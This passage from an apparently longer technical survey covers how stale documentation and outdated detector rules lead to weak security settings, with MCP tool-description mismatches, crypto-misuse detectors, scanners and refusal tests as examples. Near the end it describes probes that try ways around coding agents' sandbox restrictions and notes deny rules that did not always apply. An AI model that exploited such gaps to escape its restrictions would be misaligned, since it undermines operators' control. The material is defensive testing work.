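Running the detector where outdated text is more common, such as in passages about recently changed code, can reduce false alarms. If 10% of those references were outdated, the two hypothetical detectors would have a precision of 90% and 64%. This is a reason to check each pull request, though occasional full audits are still necessary to find text that was wrong from the start.

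### Tool descriptions

Agents also depend on short descriptions of the tools they can call. Under MCP, the protocol for connecting models to outside tools, the model chooses a tool based on its name, its inputs and the developer's description. The model normally doesn't see the tool's code.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools written in Python. Its detector, DCIChecker, collects the tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network. It then prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, once to judge whether the description and the code are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the model gets both explanations and decides. The second prompt is useful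 because models' answers vary with the wording of the question, as Kiecker and colleagues also found.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. The most common problem was a description that claimed more than the code could do. Some of the mismatches concerned safeguards:

- A tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange promised a prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution". The code placed the order without asking.
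- A tool described as running database queries "safely" ran any command it received, including ones that change data.
- A tool described as converting a local PDF file uploaded the file to an outside service.

An agent that trusts the first description may submit an order believing that a person must still approve it. The harness can't correct this mistake unless it has its own rule requiring approval for that tool. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the descriptions were once accurate, so some are probably plans or exaggerations rather than outdated documentation.

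The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand and found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches, so they report a precision of 96.00% and a recall of 97.46%. The precision is plausible, since it comes from a random sample of the alarms. The recall is too high, because flagged tools made up half of the sample but only about a ninth of the tools that had a description to check. DCIChecker left about 15,100 of those tools unflagged. If it missed a mismatch in 2.5% of them, as in the sample, it missed about 380 and correctly found about 1,830, which gives a recall of 83%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only five missed mismatches.

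DCIChecker's precision is much higher than DocPrism's. A newer model and access to the called functions probably both helped, but the two papers also define errors differently. For example, Shi and colleagues count a vague description such as "process some data" as a mismatch.

### Two security cases

None of these researchers tested their detectors specifically on outdated security advice, but the methods make it fairly clear what each detector would do. The table compares a simple renamed function with two security examples. In the first, a file-storage library's documentation describes uploaded files as private by default, but a new version makes them public by default. In the second, the recommended iteration count for PBKDF2 has risen from 1,000 to 600,000.

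| What is wrong | Looking up names | Asking a language model | Tests from the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text uses a function's old name | Detects it | Detects it if the model can search the project | Probably misses it |
| The library's default is now public | Misses it | Detects it if the model sees the default | Can detect it |
| A cloud service's default is now public | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the tests use the real service |
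| The code uses 600,000 iterations, the text 1,000 | Usually misses it | Detects it | May detect it |
| The code and the text both use 1,000 iterations | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Tests are the most promising method for the changed library default. A test could upload a file without choosing a setting, then try to read it as a stranger. The read would succeed with the real library but should fail with a version written from the documentation. This works only if the language model thinks to test a stranger's access and the documentation mentions the default. The model could also find the change by reading the code, if it has opened the file that contains the default.

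CASCADE would probably miss the renamed function, which is the easiest case for DOCER. A test that calls a missing function doesn't compile, and CASCADE doesn't count such tests as evidence of a fault. A project could therefore use both methods, looking up names after every change and running the slower checks only on documentation of its safeguards.

All three miss the last case because the text agrees with the code, and OWASP's current recommendation isn't in the project.

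### Keeping the text current

Updating the text together with the code seems to be the most effective practice. In Ghimire and Damian's study, most stale paths that weren't corrected the same day stayed wrong. Shi and colleagues likewise advise developers to maintain tool descriptions alongside the code, claim only what the tool already does, and disclose its side effects.

A check that blocks the change can enforce this for simple facts. Several documents in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository stated how many skills (sets of instructions for particular tasks) the repository contained. Without such a check, agents that added a skill left at least one of these numbers wrong in all three runs. With the check, their first attempt to save the change failed with a list of the wrong lines, and they corrected all of them in both runs that they completed. However, each check covered only one kind of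 mistake, and a different kind of outdated statement turned up within one to nine days of each new check.

When a program can't verify a statement, a project can still record which code the statement describes. *Codified Context* (2026) provides a script that links each part of a program to its specification. At the start of a session, the script warns the agent if somebody has recently changed the code but not the specification. The paper reports at least two cases where outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Jarmak recommends storing a hash of the source, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the source does. Both methods narrow down what somebody has to reread, but neither shows whether the text is wrong, since most changes to code don't affect its documentation.

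Agents can help detect and repair outdated documentation during ordinary work. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents reported every conflict between the instruction file and the code when told to, though an agent can only report conflicts in files it reads. Treude and Baltes suggest, but haven't tested, using a name-lookup tool to find stale references and a language model to search the project's history for the new name. This should work well for renamed functions, because a person or a program can check the proposed name against the history.

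A fingerprint of the source doesn't help with the PBKDF2 setting, because the source hasn't changed. Jarmak also recommends giving persistent guidance an owner, a reason, a trigger for review and a condition for deletion. For the iteration count, the reason could be a link to OWASP's recommendation, and the trigger could be a yearly date for the owner to compare the count with that recommendation.

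## Detecting wrong security settings

A setting that makes a folder of customer files public has the same effect whether the agent got it from an old manual, a forum answer or the model's training, so people can look for the fault in the finished program without knowing where it came from. To test for it, they need a statement of what the safeguard must do, such as "a stranger can't read uploaded files". This statement contains no setting names or version numbers, so it stays correct when a new version of the library is released.

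Checking the safeguard can also reveal faults that comparing the documentation with the code can't. For example, a manual and a program may both specify 1,000 iterations of PBKDF2, which is too few. But correcting only the program's setting leaves the manual outdated, and the next agent that reads it may repeat the mistake.

### Tracing a value back from a security call

A text search can find a call that names MD5 directly. A key is harder to check because it often passes through several variables and functions before the program uses it. CryptoGuard, the checker that Mousavi and colleagues ran on GPT-4's Java code, follows such values backwards without running the program. Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *CryptoGuard*, explain the method with an example that can be condensed to this:

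```java
String key = Context.getProperty("pass.key");
if (key == null) {
    key = "defaultkey";
}
byte[] keyBytes = key.getBytes("UTF-8");
SecretKeySpec spec = new SecretKeySpec(keyBytes, "AES");
```

To check whether the program contains a fixed encryption key, CryptoGuard takes these steps:

1. It finds the call that sets the key, `SecretKeySpec`, and selects the argument that holds it, `keyBytes`.
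2. It works backwards through every statement that affects this argument, including statements in other functions. Here `keyBytes` comes from `key`, which is either a configured value or the text `defaultkey`. These statements form a *backward slice*.
3. It collects the constants in the slice, which are `UTF-8`, `pass.key` and `defaultkey`.
4. It discards constants that can't be the key. `UTF-8` is a text encoding, and `pass.key` is only the name under which the program looks up the configured value.
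5. It reports `defaultkey` as a hard-coded key, which the program uses if an administrator never configures another.

Without step 4, developers would get far too many alarms. In CryptoGuard's test on 46 Apache projects, this kind of filtering removed 76% of the alarms from the eight rules that look for constants. Across all 16 rules, 1,277 of the 1,295 remaining alarms were correct, a precision of 98.61%. One correct alarm was for Apache Ranger, which controls access to data. Its password-based encryption code set the iteration count to the length of the password plus one.

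CryptoGuard found 85 of 96 misuses in a benchmark, a recall of 89%, and raised no false alarms on 16 correct programs. All 11 misses came from its filtering. For example, if a programmer writes a key as hexadecimal text and passes it through a conversion function, CryptoGuard can misidentify the text as the name of a stored value and discard it. CryptoGuard's developers also wrote the benchmark, so its recall on unfamiliar code may be lower.

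A correct alarm doesn't always require a fix. For example, Apache Hadoop's developers told Rahaman and colleagues that Hadoop uses MD5 to check the consistency of file blocks, in a setting where they don't assume an attacker. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) calls alarms that developers won't act on "effective false positives". The 98.61% figure includes such alarms as correct, so the share of alarms that lead to a fix is lower.

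### Newer tests of misuse detectors

Oracle built a similar analysis into Parfait, its code-checking platform. *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020) reports overall precision of 86.62% and recall of 98.40%, with no false alarms in eleven large applications.

A benchmark written by tool builders mostly contains the forms of misuse they thought of. Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, instead collected real calls from 20,508 Android apps for connected devices. Some developers had selected the obsolete cipher RC2 by a numeric code instead of its name. The researchers tested popular detectors on 23 basic forms of security call, 12 of which no detector could analyse. Those 12 accounted for about 12,800 of the 59,000 calls that the 23 forms represent, so the detectors handled common forms better than rare ones.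 Agents probably write mostly common forms, though I know of no measurement of this.

A detector that records values while the program runs, such as *CRYLOGGER* (2020), doesn't need to trace how the program assembled them. However, it checks only the calls the program makes during a test run.

Detectors also differ in what they check and what they flag. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, ran four detectors on 328 projects in Go, a language common in server software. Each detector covered between 4 and 13 of 14 kinds of misuse. Together they flagged 6,152 places, and all four agreed on only 1.3%. Much of this disagreement is due to the difference in coverage, but even for faulty connection settings, which all four check, they agreed on only 80 of 1,391 lines (6%).

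Agreement between detectors was a useful sign that an alarm was correct. The researchers inspected five connection alarms that detectors shared, and all five were correct, whereas three of the five they inspected that only Gosec raised were false. But a team that acts only on alarms that detectors share would miss low iteration counts, because only one detector, Gopher, checks for them. Gopher also failed to analyse 75 of the 328 projects.

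Language models can do the same job. *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi, 2024) found that ChatGPT with carefully designed prompts could outperform leading detectors, mainly on CryptoGuard's benchmark. *Beyond Static Tools* (2024) reports that the GPT model it tested raised many false alarms. Both studies are too old to show how well current models do. The benchmark had also been public for years, so ChatGPT may have seen the answers in training.

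A newer approach gives models evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement. In *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents write unusual test messages and send each one to many libraries that implement the same standard. If one library accepts a message that the others reject, an agent judges whether the difference matters for security. People review the important cases, and agents then check programs that depend on that library.

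The researchers cite an earlier case in which a library accepted login tokens signed with a key contained in the token itself, so an attacker could forge a token by supplying the key. The standard permits such keys, and the library's developers expected each application to decide which ones to trust. The verification call looks normal to a detector that checks only the application's code.

Chai covered 47 libraries and found two severe faults in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently audited wolfSSL and missed both. Chai also produced more than 100 findings in applications, which were still under investigation when the paper appeared. It can't detect a weakness that all the libraries share, or a setting that no standard message would reveal, such as an iteration count.

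### When a detector's rules go out of date

A detector, like Mousavi and colleagues' benchmark, can contain outdated recommendations. According to SandboxAQ's *Password-based Key Derivation*, OWASP recommended 10,000 iterations of PBKDF2 in 2015, far fewer than it does now.

CryptoGuard's rule from 2018 and CRYLOGGER's from 2020 both flag iteration counts below 1,000. CodeAnt AI's *Insufficient pbkdf2 work factor sha256* describes a rule based on OWASP's recommendation of 600,000. A program with 10,000 iterations therefore passes the two older checks and fails the newer one. An agent that follows a manual from 2015 and then runs CryptoGuard would wrongly conclude that its setting is fine.

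The minimum iteration count depends on the hash function. *Minimum Password Settings* gives 210,000 for SHA-512, 600,000 for SHA-256 and 1,300,000 for SHA-1. A detector therefore needs an up-to-date threshold for each hash function, and it has to trace both the function and the iteration count to apply the right one.

How a detector fails when its rules are outdated depends partly on whether they list faults or secure uses. CryptoGuard lists known faults, so it misses a newly discovered weakness until somebody adds it. CogniCrypt, another Java detector, lists secure uses and reports everything else. If its list is outdated, it may raise a false alarm about a new, secure function, which developers will at least notice. Neither approach helps when an accepted value becomes weak, and *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild* (2020) gives the example of SHA-1. CogniCrypt would keep accepting such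 a function until somebody removed it from the list.

The code that detectors read also changes. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran several versions of three general security scanners on 20,000 C and C++ cases from 2016 to 2025. They scored each version with F1, which combines precision and recall. On average, a 2024 release of CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser, scored lower on newer code than on older code, whatever the gap in years. Two releases of Infer, another scanner, scored higher on newer code, so no single rate of decline applies to all scanners.

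Old detectors can also keep developers on old versions of other software. Lu and colleagues compiled the programs in their 2026 experiment with Java 8, released in 2014, to keep them compatible with CryptoGuard.

### Deprecation warnings and scanners

Three other automatic checks are common in software projects, and each uses different information.

| Check | What it examines | Example it catches | Example it misses |
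|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warning | Calls to functions that the maintainers have marked as deprecated | `ssl.wrap_socket`, before its removal from Python | MD5 passed to a function that isn't deprecated |
| Dependency scanner | The project's libraries and their versions, compared with a database of known vulnerabilities | `requests` 2.31.0 | `verify=False` with the newest version of `requests` |
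| Configuration scanner | Configuration files or the settings of a live cloud account | A storage folder open to the public | A setting that does the opposite of what its name suggests |

Deprecation warnings are the easiest check, because the compiler or the running program produces them. But maintainers can attach them only to something they control, such as a function. In Java, "MD5" is text passed to a general hashing function that is still current, so the compiler doesn't warn about it. Python also hides most deprecation warnings by default unless code in the main script triggers them, so an agent may need to turn them on. Of the four Go detectors, only Gopher checks for deprecated functions, and Andersson and Monperrus judged its 99 warnings excessive.

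A dependency scanner can find a vulnerable library only if the library has a name and version to look up. It would have missed the unsafe XML code in Lucene-Solr, which matched a Stack Overflow answer rather than a package. It also doesn't report misuse inside a library unless somebody has recorded it as a vulnerability. This is a large gap, because about 95% of the misuses that Rahaman and colleagues found in 6,181 Android apps were in bundled libraries. Running a misuse detector on the libraries as well would find some of the misuses that the scanner doesn't report.

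Configuration scanners are useful for checking safeguards that don't appear in the program's code. A scanner that reads only project files would have missed the danger from Google's old map keys, but one connected to the cloud account could list the keys and the services each one can reach. If a setting is absent from a file, the scanner also needs the correct default for the installed version.

Even a correct reading of the configuration file can be misleading. Andersson and Monperrus describe a fault in Traefik, a program that directs web traffic, that disabled certificate verification when a user turned it on. A configuration scanner would not have flagged the setting.

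### Testing that a safeguard refuses

A *refusal test* attempts something that the safeguard should forbid and passes only if the attempt fails. For a file-storage service, the test uploads a private file and requests it without logging in. A second test logs in as the file's owner, requests the same file, and checks that the contents are correct. If the service is down, the refusal test still passes, but the second test fails and reveals the problem.

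A test should also check why a connection was refused. To test certificate checking, a program can connect to a test server whose certificate carries the wrong name. The test should pass only if the connection fails with a certificate error, since a typo in the address can also make it fail.

Because these tests check behaviour, they can detect errors from many sources. They would have caught the Traefik fault and the rate limiters that DryRun's agents wrote but never connected. They can also catch errors caused by misunderstood documentation. Andersson and Monperrus mention a Go library for login tokens whose unclear documentation of errors led developers to accept invalid tokens. A test that submits a forged token would detect this mistake.

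Refusal tests can't detect every wrong setting. For example, a login page rejects a wrong password whether the password hash uses 1,000 iterations or 600,000. A test can instead read the iteration count stored with the hash and compare it with a minimum, which somebody has to keep current.

The team should also decide the expected result before the agent writes the test. If the agent bases both the code and the test on the same outdated page, the test may pass even though both are wrong.

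The same kind of test works for restrictions on the agent itself. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured how 12 coding agents performed under limits on their network access, files and privileges. Before each agent started, probes attempted operations that each restriction should block, including ways around it. Other probes checked whether permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again in a new sandbox.

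They did this to keep faulty setups out of their measurements, but a developer could use the same rule and refuse to start an agent until all the probes pass. Such probes could have revealed the Claude Code deny rules that didn't always apply. Probes that run only at the start won't detect a setting that changes later in the session.

The probes also don't test for restrictions that nobody configured. Davidovich and colleagues protected most system files against changes but deliberately left them readable. A team that wanted to keep passwords in those files secret would also need to block reading and add a probe that tries to read the files.

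### Checks that pass without testing anything

A check can report success because it examined nothing, like the outdated test command in pyflow. Security scanners have a similar problem. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, every run of the scanner Semgrep reported success, but 78.96% of the cases had logged parsing problems or timeouts. Semgrep may still have analysed the vulnerable code in some of those cases, but a report with no findings could mean either that the code is clean or that the scanner didn't fully analyse it.

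The simplest protection is to require at least one completed test. A minimum close to the usual number is better, because a suite of 40 tests would meet the first requirement even if only one still ran. Skipped tests shouldn't count. The count should come from the test program itself, not be inferred from the command's success. For a scanner, the number to check is how many files it fully analysed.

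A team should also include a known failing case, because a count doesn't show whether the tests can detect a fault. For a misuse detector, this can be a small file with a deliberately weak setting, which the detector must report on every run. For a refusal test, the team can switch the safeguard off in a separate test copy and require the test to fail.

The failing case should use a setting that the old rule accepts but current guidance rejects. A file with 500 iterations of PBKDF2 would trigger CryptoGuard's old rule and make it look up to date, whereas one with 10,000 would reveal the outdated threshold. The file should go through the same scan as the real code, with the same settings. A scanner that times out on large files may still finish a small one, so the team also needs the count of analysed files.

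This check is stronger if the detector is also run on a corrected copy of the failing case, which must not trigger the alarm. A detector that raises the same alarm before and after the repair may not have detected the fault. In Tang and colleagues' data, the number of alarms barely distinguished vulnerable code from repaired code. Among the projects with the largest drops in score, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alarms involved a line that the repair had changed.

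### Matching checks to changes

None of these studies compared the checks on safeguards built from outdated documentation. The table below is therefore based on how each check works.

| What changed after somebody wrote the text | Example | Checks that would catch the wrong setting | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers removed a function | `ssl.wrap_socket` | Running the code that calls it; a deprecation warning before the removal | Dependency scanner |
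| The software now ignores an old setting | `private: true` in the file-storage library | Refusal test; a configuration check that rejects unknown settings | A scanner that only looks for the old line |
| A default became less strict | Uploaded files are now public | Refusal test; configuration scanner with the new default | Deprecation warning; dependency scanner |
| The recommended value rose | PBKDF2 iterations, from 1,000 to 600,000 | Misuse detector or test with a current minimum | Refusal test at login; CryptoGuard's 2018 rule |
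| Somebody found a vulnerability in a recommended library version | `requests` 2.31.0 | Dependency scanner with a current database | Deprecation warning; ordinary tests |
| An existing key gained access to another service | Google's map keys and Gemini | Scan of the live cloud account; refusal test with the public key | Any check that reads only the project's files |
| An agent's permission rule now covers something else | `Read(/secrets/**)` in Claude Code | Probes before the agent starts | Checking only that the rule is present |
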